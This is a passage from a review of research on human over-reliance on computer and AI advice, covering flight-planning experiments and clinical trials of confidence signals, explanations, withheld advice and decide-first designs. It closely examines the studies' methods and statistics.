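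Three sketchers never looked at the wind map. One pilot sketched a southern route, confirmed that it had no forecast turbulence and chose it without drawing another. In their longer account of the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues note that making people sketch does not ensure that they compare alternatives or consult the relevant data.

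The pilots who got better routes from the computer did not necessarily understand the situation better. Only three of the ten in the constraints group looked at the winds, compared with seven sketchers. Their tool searched for the shortest route, not the one with the best wind, and that route happened to have tailwinds. If the winds had been reversed, pilots who accepted it without looking at them could have ended up on a slower route.

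### The poor suggestion

In Case 3, scattered thunderstorms lay between Cheyenne, Wyoming, and San Antonio, Texas. The computer's suggested route went east, through a gap between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two could have closed the gap. The computer suggested the route because the forecast showed the gap open and the computer treated the forecast as certain.

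This is an example of brittleness, a system's failure in situations its designers did not anticipate. The researchers knew about this weakness and chose a case that would expose it, with a weather pattern based on real data. An airline that bought such a system might learn of the weakness only when the system produced a bad route.

The controls in the constraints version could also mislead. Pilots who asked for no turbulence and no precipitation got the eastern route, while those who accepted light turbulence and light precipitation got a better one to the west. Although it sounds safer, the stricter setting produced the more dangerous route because it ruled out mild weather that the aircraft could handle and did not account for the risk that a severe storm would move. One pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation, got the western route and took it. Another asked for none, got the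 eastern route, studied the weather further and sketched a western route himself.

One pilot in the sketching group, three in the constraints group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route. Smith and colleagues write that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route, but the numbers are too small to support this. Five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups chose the eastern route. If the design had made no difference, chance would have split those five at least as unevenly as four to one about 30% of the time.

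Both accounts also end by stressing that a design could induce 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. But 10% of sketchers chose the same plan without any suggestion, so even if the difference is real, the best estimate of the suggestion's effect is 30 percentage points.

### Why blind trust does not explain the choice

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group developed more than one kind of route, so at least three of the four who accepted the computer's suggestion had looked at an alternative in detail. This doesn't fit the obvious explanation that the four trusted the computer and stopped thinking. The group explored more than either of the others, a statistically significant difference. The comparison may somewhat overstate how much they explored, because they started with one route on the screen and probably had to add only one more to be counted, while a pilot sketching routes had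 to draw two.

The pilots compared the routes poorly. One compared the suggestion with the original route before looking at the weather map. He then sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected the western route and returned to the eastern one. Several others in the group similarly dismissed the alternative for a single fault and then accepted the suggestion by default, without considering how the storms on either side of it might develop.

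The computer had suggested the eastern route because it had no forecast turbulence, so an alternative with any turbulence was bound to look worse on the turbulence display. No display showed the danger that the gap would close. Pilots had to think of that themselves, and those given a suggestion had less reason to do so than someone working out each leg.

The moderate turbulence they found may also have been easy to avoid, because the aircraft could fly above it, at up to 33,000 feet. A pilot in the constraints group who found moderate turbulence on his own western route raised the altitude of that leg. Pilots with a finished alternative on the screen had less need to repair the route they had just sketched.

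The sketcher who chose the eastern route is further evidence against blind trust, since the computer had suggested nothing to him. He picked each leg by asking which next point was farther from a storm, and never compared the whole eastern route with the whole western one. Psychologists call this elimination by aspects, in which a person discards an option because of one feature without weighing that feature against the others. Building a route leg by leg had made sketchers more careful in Case 1, but here it led one of them into the gap.

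He had also made a simpler mistake. He planned the early part of the flight from the forecast map, which showed storms just south of Pueblo, Colorado, although the current map showed none there. Other pilots did the same and seemed not to notice which map they were looking at. After the exercise, both this sketcher and the pilot who had rejected the western route because of turbulence said they preferred going west. They could recognise the better route, but their way of working had led them to the other one.

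The four pilots in the automatic group still over-relied on the computer, but Layton and colleagues call that label too shallow to guide a designer because it doesn't identify which display or step led to the outcome. A designer who blames trust may add a warning that the computer can be wrong, while one who knows that pilots compared the routes on turbulence alone can change what the system displays.

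Trust may still have contributed. The automatic group had received good suggestions in Cases 1 and 2, just before the poor one, and a pilot who expects a good suggestion may search harder for faults in his own route than in the computer's. The researchers did not measure trust or vary the order of the cases. Varying the order would help to show how much the earlier good suggestions mattered.

Pilots in the automatic group had every tool for exploring, and most of them used one. A researcher who counted only the alternatives they developed in Case 3 would have concluded that the suggestion widened their thinking. To find the problem, the researcher would also need to check whether pilots applied the same tests to every route. Similarly, a physician who sees a suggested diagnosis might consider another, drop it because one test result does not fit, and never ask whether the suggestion has a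 worse flaw.

### When pilots disagree for good reasons

Case 4 involved a single storm near Dallas on a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The computer suggested passing north of it. Going south took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel, but pilots normally pass storms on the upwind side, which was the south because the storm was moving northeast. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, 17 went north, and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude.

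Layton and colleagues found no clear effect of the design here, perhaps because there were fewer plausible routes to search. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north and five did in each of the other groups, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers see no objective way to say which pilots were right, since some gave more weight to fuel and time and others to the chance that the storm would grow.

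Agreement with the computer is a poor measure of performance in a case like this. The route-finding tool searched for the shortest acceptable route, so its suggestion favoured economy. If such suggestions led more pilots to fly north, the pilots would not be making errors, but the airline's routes would come to reflect the software's search criteria more than its crews' judgement.

### Dispatchers and military planners

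The researchers ran an identical study with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes for a living, and described it in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993). *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) covers both the dispatchers and 30 pilots, apparently those from the original study. It reports that a suggestion shown while people are still evaluating the problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives.

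According to the 1997 paper, organisations usually protect themselves against brittleness by leaving the final decision to a person, whose expertise is meant to catch the computer's mistakes. This safeguard works best if the person assesses the problem independently of the computer. An early suggestion weakens this independence, so the person may overlook the same danger as the system.

The dispatchers make the finding more credible because their profession and habits differ from those of pilots. But the same team used the same software for both groups, so the results could still depend on features of that system.

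In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder looked for the same effect in military planning. Eighteen people with experience in the US armed forces listed the ways an enemy might position its units in three scenarios, with help from the program Weasel. In one scenario, Weasel's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy defended all possible approaches.

Average scores did not fall in that scenario, and Weasel improved them over the three scenarios combined. However, some participants repeated its omission. The paper puts their number at three in one sentence and at five in the next, compared with one who made the same omission when working by hand. By the higher count, three of the five were experts, although experts made up only five of the 18 participants. The numbers are tiny, but there is no sign in them that expertise protected people from repeating the program's omission.

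Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky answer. This is plausible, because a planner can add to a list without rejecting anything on it, while a pilot has to give up the suggested route to choose a better one. The two studies also differed in their tasks, participants and scoring, so they cannot establish that the kind of brittleness explains their different results.

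The military study also raises doubts about having people explore a problem before they see a suggestion. Hayes and colleagues report that in the flight-planning research, people who had done this seemed less affected by a poor suggestion. In their own study, four of the five participants who repeated Weasel's omission had produced their own answers first. This is weak evidence against the remedy, since two of the three procedures began with unaided work, and about that many would be expected if the order made no difference.

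### Changing the design

Layton and colleagues argue that it would be too simplistic for airlines just to make pilots do more of the work. In Case 3, one sketcher chose the poor eastern route, and another flew all the way around the storms to the east, using 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route required. Two others each made six attempts before they settled on a route, which a crew might not have time to do in an emergency.

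The researchers instead want the computer to help with the search in a way that makes pilots look at the important data. In one proposal, the computer shows its best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare them. In Case 3, the automatic group would have seen a western route at the start, instead of having to work one out and justify it over the route the computer had already suggested. The researchers warn that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one that the computer had not found.

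Another proposal leaves the choice of route to the pilot but narrows the search. The computer would hide or dim every airway with more than, say, light turbulence, and the pilot would build a route from the rest. This could preserve the leg-by-leg thinking that helped in Case 1 while making good routes easier to find. It would not solve the problem in Case 3 by itself, because the airways through the gap would look clear as long as the computer treated the forecast as certain.

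A third proposal deals with that weakness directly: the computer could warn pilots when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or not suggest the route. Designers would have to foresee the danger, so this would protect mainly against failures they already know about. According to Hayes and colleagues, Smith and colleagues also hypothesised that a computer could comment on plans that people had made themselves.

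The researchers recommend some smaller changes to the system. It should make it obvious whether a map shows current or forecast weather, since labelling the map was not enough. It should combine related information, such as precipitation and turbulence at different altitudes, in one display. Some pilots could not interpret the wind charts, so giving them more data of that kind would not have helped. The researchers also suggest having dispatchers and flight crews review each other's plans, which would add a reviewer who had not worked through the problem in the same way.

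Designers also need to test their systems on specific cases. Before the experiment, Layton and colleagues predicted in general terms that pilots who received suggestions would think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but they did not foresee that sketchers would fly farther from the storm in Case 1. They admit that they had overlooked the forecast's uncertainty much as the pilots with suggested routes did. They recommend predicting what users will look at and think at each step in a wide range of scenarios, then checking those predictions with real users.

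The experiment did not test any of these redesigns, but some current planning tools resemble the first proposal. In Aviation Week's *From Reactive to Predictive*, Zoran Savic describes AI software that recommends several solutions for dispatchers to choose from. Skywise (2026), which sells flight-planning software, describes a tool that lets dispatchers at the cargo airline Kalitta Air compare several fully calculated routes. The company reports preliminary results of 2% more available cargo capacity and arrivals up to 41 minutes faster.

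Those gains resemble the ones that computer help produced in Case 2, where the best route was also the most efficient. They would not reveal a weakness like the one in Case 3, where the danger came from something the computer did not calculate. To test for that weakness, an airline would have to give its dispatchers cases in which every suggested route has the same hidden flaw, and count how many dispatchers look for a different route.

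## Warning signals, explanations and withheld advice

The poor route in the flight-planning experiment looked just like the good ones on the screen, so pilots had no hint that it needed closer checking. Clinicians have the same difficulty with software that is usually right. Designers have tried to help by adding a warning signal that indicates how reliable a recommendation is, explaining it, or withholding advice that is probably wrong.

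### A traffic light for chatbot advice

The Lahore team tested a warning signal after finding that physicians with AI training still followed a chatbot's mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports a randomized trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

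According to the trial's registry record, the light's colour depended on the average of three confidence ratings for the recommendation, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models gave 100%.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference to scores on the three vignettes with correct advice, they added about 15 points on the three with errors. But some physicians may have accepted good advice because they saw a green or orange light, in which case part of the gain came from less under-reliance. The physicians saw both signals together, so the trial can't show how much the traffic light contributed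 by itself.

A higher score does not prove better judgement either. The light's colour comes with no explanation. A physician who sees red and rereads the vignette is using the light to widen their own judgement, while one who rejects the advice because the light is red is deferring to the light. Both will score well as long as the light is right. To tell them apart, researchers would have to include some misleading lights and test whether physicians still caught errors under a green light and accepted good advice under a red one.

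Relying on a second machine can be sensible if it makes different mistakes from the first. But GPT-5.1, one of the three models that rated the advice, had also produced it. This may have mattered little in the trial, where the researchers had planted the errors. In a hospital GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and a model that recommends a wrong diagnosis may also rate it highly. The other two models could do the same.

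Errors were also far more common in the trial than they would be with a good chatbot, so a larger share of the chatbot's red lights would be false alarms. The table shows the result for 100 recommendations if the light turns red for 80% of wrong ones and 10% of right ones.

| | Half of the advice is wrong | One in ten recommendations is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 45, of which 40 are on wrong advice (89%) | 17, of which 8 are on wrong advice (47%) |
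| Other lights | 55, of which 10 are on wrong advice (18%) | 83, of which 2 are on wrong advice (2%) |

If half of the advice is wrong, a physician can reject everything with a red light and seldom be mistaken. But if only a tenth is wrong, a physician who does this rejects nine good recommendations for every eight bad ones. Physicians in ordinary practice would therefore need to check more for themselves after a red light than those in the trial did, even though the light would be equally accurate.

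### When the signal is wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested misleading signals with 184 members of the public. The participants answered 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. The advice was right for half of the puzzles. The label was helpful in eight puzzles, where right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. It was misleading in seven, where these pairings were reversed, and the other five had the medium label.

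Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with the helpful labels and by only two with the misleading ones. Misleading labels caused both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the effect on under-reliance was stronger. Participants who started with a wrong answer usually rejected correct advice labelled low-confidence. Those who started with a correct answer usually kept it even when wrong advice was labelled high-confidence, although they gave it up more often than when the advice was labelled low-confidence.

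Misleading labels were much more common here than they should be in a well-tested system, and puzzle-solvers have no medical training to fall back on. The result still shows that a signal's average effect isn't enough to judge it by. A hospital would also need to know how often the signal misleads, and in which patients.

### Accuracy on similar cases

A confidence figure is calibrated if, for example, predictions given a figure of 80% are right 80% of the time. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, found that a calibrated figure was inadequate alone, and that presenting it as a frequency, such as "right in eight of 10 cases", helped.

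A local reliability signal shows the user how accurate the system has been on similar past cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared this signal with others in an experiment with 272 US adults who were recruited online and were not clinicians. Each participant saw details of 40 people, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

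The researchers produced the local signal by training a second, simpler model to predict where the first one made mistakes. The second model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for the person's group.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
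| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the groups shown the confidence figure or the local signal did significantly better than participants without AI. Both groups also scored slightly higher than the 80% they would have reached by always following the AI. Overall accuracy probably helped so little because it is the same for every case, so it cannot show which predictions to doubt.

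The researchers had arranged for about half of the AI's errors to come with a misleadingly high figure. For these errors, the odds that participants followed the AI were 2.8 times as high with the confidence figure as with the prediction alone, and 1.9 times as high with the local signal. When the figure was suitably low, the odds fell by 39% and 45% respectively. These effects roughly cancelled out, and neither signal significantly reduced over-reliance across all the errors. Most of the improvement came from participants accepting correct predictions more often.

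*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article by several of the same researchers, applies these results to physicians. It describes the local signal as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures do not support this, because in those cases people were more likely to follow the AI with the local signal than with no signal. The local signal did less harm than the confidence figure, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also learned after every decision whether they were right, which would have helped them learn how useful the signals were. Physicians rarely get such feedback.

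A local signal still has a practical advantage over a confidence figure because a hospital can check it against its own records. For example, it could compare the software's reports with final diagnoses for patients over 80 with previous lung disease. But deciding which patients count as similar is difficult. A group that is too broad hides the cases where the software fails, and one that is too narrow has too few patients to give a reliable figure.

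### Explanations that did not prevent errors

Many researchers hoped that explanations would let clinicians spot bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known clinical test of this idea. Clinicians in 13 US states read vignettes of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations highlighted the areas of an image that had most influenced the prediction.

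*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that a standard AI model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. The researchers also showed clinicians predictions from models they had made systematically biased. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

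A saliency map highlights the part of an image where a model found its evidence, but it doesn't show why that evidence points to one disease. A bright patch over the lower lung could appear whether a diagnosis of pneumonia is right or wrong. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, make the same objection to saliency maps and to Shapley values, which measure how much each piece of data contributed to a prediction. They argue that neither lets a physician verify the answer.

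### When an explanation makes checking easier

An explanation helps clinicians catch errors if it contains something they can check, and if the check tends to fail when the advice is wrong. The explanation for the false ALS diagnosis in the first Lahore trial could be checked in this way, because it cited a test that appeared nowhere in the vignette. Checking must also take less work than solving the case from scratch, or a busy clinician will not do it.

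Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases and its explanations sound equally convincing whether it is right or wrong. A convincing explanation may raise a clinician's confidence, but the advice still has an 80% chance of being right. Now suppose she checks the stated reasons against the patient's record, and they hold up for 90% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones. Of 100 recommendations, 72 right and six wrong ones pass the check, so 92% of those that pass are right. Eight right and 14 wrong ones fail, so only 36% of those that fail are right.

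An experiment that includes only correct advice cannot show whether participants checked the advice or were persuaded by it without checking, since both would increase agreement with the AI and therefore accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it has this limitation.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) included wrong advice, though its task was a visual puzzle rather than a medical one. Participants who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw the probability that the AI's answer was right agreed with 75.8% of correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of wrong ones. These results would be expected if the explanations mostly persuaded people to agree with the AI.

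Persuasion can nevertheless raise accuracy. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the explanations give better results when

84.2 × *p* + 16.2 × (1 − *p*) > 75.8 × *p* + 37.5 × (1 − *p*),

which means when the AI is right in more than about 72% of cases. The differences between the types of support were only descriptive, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly among them, so the exact threshold means little. But it shows how a study can find that explanations help on average even though they make people worse at catching errors.

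### Newer clinical tests of explanations

In their review, Jackson and colleagues found mixed results for explanations, so some kinds may work better than others. Researchers have since tested different kinds against each other.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and it could have come from seeing the scans again, since the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

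Written reasoning gives clinicians more to check than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from brief descriptions and scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

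Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Part of this advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for whether the advice was right, but the advantage was no longer significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

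Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures for wrong advice give little support to this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those with little or no explanation. GPT-4 made only four or five errors in each of these formats, and not always in the same cases, so a modest protective effect could exist. The reasoning is at least as likely to have helped by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. Radiologists followed the advice about as often whether or not the explanation was correct.

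Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, found that the layout of an explanation changed how physicians felt about it but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung diseases with explanations in the form of decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. They trusted highlighted text most, found decision trees the least demanding and took longest with flowcharts. Their accuracy was above 95% whether the AI was more or less reliable, so no format could have improved it much. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment did not test whether having one helped.

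Strong and colleagues cite a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. They also found studies in which clinicians relied too much on advice when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. A clinician in a hurry can read an explanation in a few seconds but may not have time to check it.

### How selective prediction works

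When advice is wrong, an explanation or a warning signal still leaves it on the screen, where it can anchor the clinician's judgement. Selective prediction withholds advice that is likely to be wrong. The model makes a prediction, and a second calculation scores its reliability, based for example on how uncertain the model is or how often it has failed on similar patients. The clinician sees the prediction only if the score is above a set threshold. Otherwise, the system abstains and the clinician decides without it.

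Raising the threshold hides more errors but also more correct predictions. To find the best threshold, researchers often use simulations in which clinicians decide the withheld cases exactly as they would if the AI did not exist. If the AI shows a share *c* of its predictions, the expected accuracy is then

*c* × (accuracy with the predictions shown) + (1 − *c*) × (unaided accuracy on the rest).

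The second half of this formula assumes that clinicians make the same decisions when an AI withholds its advice as when they have no AI. They may not, because the two situations are different.

### The experiment with clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Most were senior hospital physicians, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The task was again to find the cause of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, or none of them. After assessing each condition, the clinicians chose which treatments to give.

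Every clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a separate score for each of the three conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. For the other 134, the system withheld scores that were likely to mislead and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm they understood that the message expressed no opinion about whether the patient had the condition.

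The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold. Only about 10% of those 28 were correct. Because the researchers did not build a system that could detect its own errors, the experiment tested how clinicians respond to a nearly ideal form of selective prediction. The table gives the results for these 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
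|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic decisions | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnoses, when the condition was absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, when it was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the advice brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI, but the kinds of error changed. Compared with no AI, false diagnoses fell by seven percentage points and missed diagnoses rose by seven. The conditions were present in roughly half of these assessments, so the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average accuracy.

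Treatment decisions recovered less. Unnecessary treatments returned to their earlier level, but missed treatments stayed high, and no other improvement offset them. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, about 11 more went without it than when clinicians had no AI. This increase was statistically significant, unlike the increase in missed diagnoses.

### Why clinicians missed more

Jabbour and colleagues suggest several causes. Clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it was not such a sign. Readers of mammograms seem to have done something similar when computer-aided detection left an image unmarked. The scores for the other conditions also remained on the screen. If the AI gave a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure would come to mind more easily, and a clinician who had found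 one good explanation for the breathing difficulty might stop looking for a second.

Clinicians also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the AI abstained than when they worked without AI (1.27 versus 1.17 on a four-point scale). The researchers speculate that this made them reason more slowly and analytically, and some research links such reasoning to more diagnostic errors. This explanation seems the weakest, because the difference is small and slower reasoning would not obviously lead to missed diagnoses rather than false ones.

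The order of the cases may also have raised the number of misses, because everyone assessed the patients without AI first and could have grown tired or more cautious later. Missed diagnoses and missed treatments were about equally common whether the wrong advice was visible or withheld, which would fit a cause that affected both groups. The comparison between those two groups is more reliable, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. In that comparison, withholding wrong advice roughly halved false diagnoses, from 44% to 21%, but did not reduce misses.

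Clinicians with less training seemed to depend more on the AI. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy from 68% to 45% among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and from 64% to 58% among physicians. The study was too small to test this difference.

### When withholding advice is worthwhile

A real system would sometimes hide good advice. In the same experiment, clinicians diagnosed 80% of the other conditions correctly without AI and 86% when they saw the AI's mostly correct predictions. Hiding a right prediction therefore costs about six points of accuracy, while hiding a wrong one gains about nine (62% instead of 53%). If *q* is the chance that a prediction is wrong, hiding it improves diagnostic accuracy only if

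9 × *q* > 6 × (1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 40%. For treatment decisions, hiding a wrong prediction gains five points and hiding a right one costs about five, so the prediction should be more likely wrong than right before the system hides it. These thresholds are rough, because the two sets of predictions concerned different conditions and patients. They also count a missed treatment and an unnecessary one as equally bad. A hospital that considers missed treatments worse would want a higher threshold, since withholding advice does not prevent them.

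Selective prediction and warning signals both depend on the system correctly identifying which of its predictions are doubtful. An incorrect prediction made with high confidence is still shown, and may also get a green light. Clinicians may then check it less than they would have without any safeguard, as participants in the income experiment did when the AI was wrong and its confidence figures were high.

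The missed treatments may be easier to address. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training to remind clinicians that they still need to assess a condition when the AI abstains. A designer could also replace "the model defers to you" with a request to assess pneumonia separately, and list the relevant findings from the patient's record. The abstention would then help widen the clinician's judgement, but the experiment tested neither the training nor a different message.

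## First or second opinion: when the physician should see the AI's answer

Selective prediction hides the AI's advice only when the system's confidence in it is low. A hospital could instead hold back all advice until the physician has recorded a diagnosis. This could protect against errors the AI makes with high confidence, because nobody has to know in advance which answers are wrong.

If a physician makes her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the AI's suggestion cannot affect which findings she notices when she first reads the patient's record. She can then compare the two diagnoses, and if they conflict, she knows that at least one is wrong.

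Deciding first does not always help, as the military planning study showed. It can also make decisions worse, because people become attached to answers they have written down. A physician who starts with the wrong diagnosis may anchor on it and resist good advice.

### Making people think first

Requiring an answer before showing advice is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people think about a problem before they can accept a solution. Others are a delay before the advice appears and a button users must press to see it. Unlike warnings, which users can ignore, these features require them to act or wait before they see the advice.

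*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an early test of all three forcing functions. Its participants, who were not clinicians, followed wrong advice less often with the forcing functions than with ordinary AI advice and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A hurried physician who dislikes such a design could defeat it by typing any diagnosis just to unlock the AI's answer.

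Deciding first may also have a drawback when the advice is good. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 student teachers in China to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it, or without any. The student teachers chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. Half of the advice was deliberately misleading. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. According to the misleading advice, this pupil was not engaged and the teacher should call on pupils at random.

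When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high for students who decided first as for those who saw the advice first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When the advice was correct, the odds were 18% lower for those who decided first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yan points out, however, that the experiment could not show that the two orders are equally good when the advice is right.

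Whether deciding first is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people who see the advice first are right in 40% of cases where the advice is wrong and 80% of cases where it is right. Yan's odds ratios imply that people who decide first would be right in about 56% and 77% of those cases, respectively. Deciding first would add 16 percentage points when the advice is wrong and subtract about three when it is right, so it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 17% of the advice is wrong. The loss is uncertain and may be zero, but a hospital with a very accurate AI cannot assume that deciding first will improve its diagnoses.

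### GPT-4 as an optional tool

Early research on chatbots found a different problem: physicians gained little from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 50 US physicians in late 2023. All could use their normal references, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. They had an hour for up to six vignettes. For each vignette, they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

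The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, based on only three runs through the vignettes.

All 22 physicians in the GPT-4 group whose records survived (three were lost) had used the chatbot, so they had not simply neglected it. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts mattered, since the researchers had refined theirs for the tests of the chatbot alone, while the physicians wrote their own. Physicians may also have seen good advice and rejected it.

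The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because models have much improved and more than a quarter of its participants had used a chatbot at most once. But it showed that physicians don't necessarily benefit from access to an accurate model, which led some of the same researchers to redesign how physicians and models work together.

### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a physician, without retraining it. They tested this version with 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, using the same six vignettes and scoring as before.

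The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each vignette into the system and saw its analysis before they answered. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted in the vignette and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and revised or kept their answers.

To broaden the physicians' thinking, the researchers had the AI list five diagnoses and seven next steps, although physicians had to give only three of each. The AI then produced a synthesis, a table showing whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of the evidence for it. The synthesis worked much like a critiquing system, which comments on a decision the user has already drafted. Physicians in the AI-second group saw the synthesis straight away, while those in the AI-first group could ask for it. Both groups could then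 discuss the case with the AI.

| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |

The paper's abstract compares these averages with a score of 90% for the AI alone, but that appears to be the AI's median, which was 89.5%. The physicians' scores are means, so they should be compared with the AI's mean of 87%, which puts the AI two points ahead of the AI-first group instead of five. Physicians with the AI did not outperform the AI alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI's score is based on only 30 answers.

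The 75% came from the AI-second group's own first answers, because the trial had no separate group without AI. The 6.8-point gain therefore compares the same physicians before and after AI help, and some of it may be due to looking at the case twice. These physicians also had reason to try less hard at first, because they knew help was coming. That probably made little difference, since physicians without GPT-4 in the earlier trial scored almost the same.

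Each vignette was worth 19 points, with 12 for findings that supported or opposed the possible diagnoses, three for naming plausible diagnoses, and only four for the final diagnosis and next steps. These scores therefore don't measure the share of correct diagnoses, and a model that lists evidence thoroughly can score well without being better at choosing the diagnosis.

Overall, scores did not differ significantly between the two orders. The AI-first group was 3.0 points ahead (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16), or roughly a third of a point out of four.

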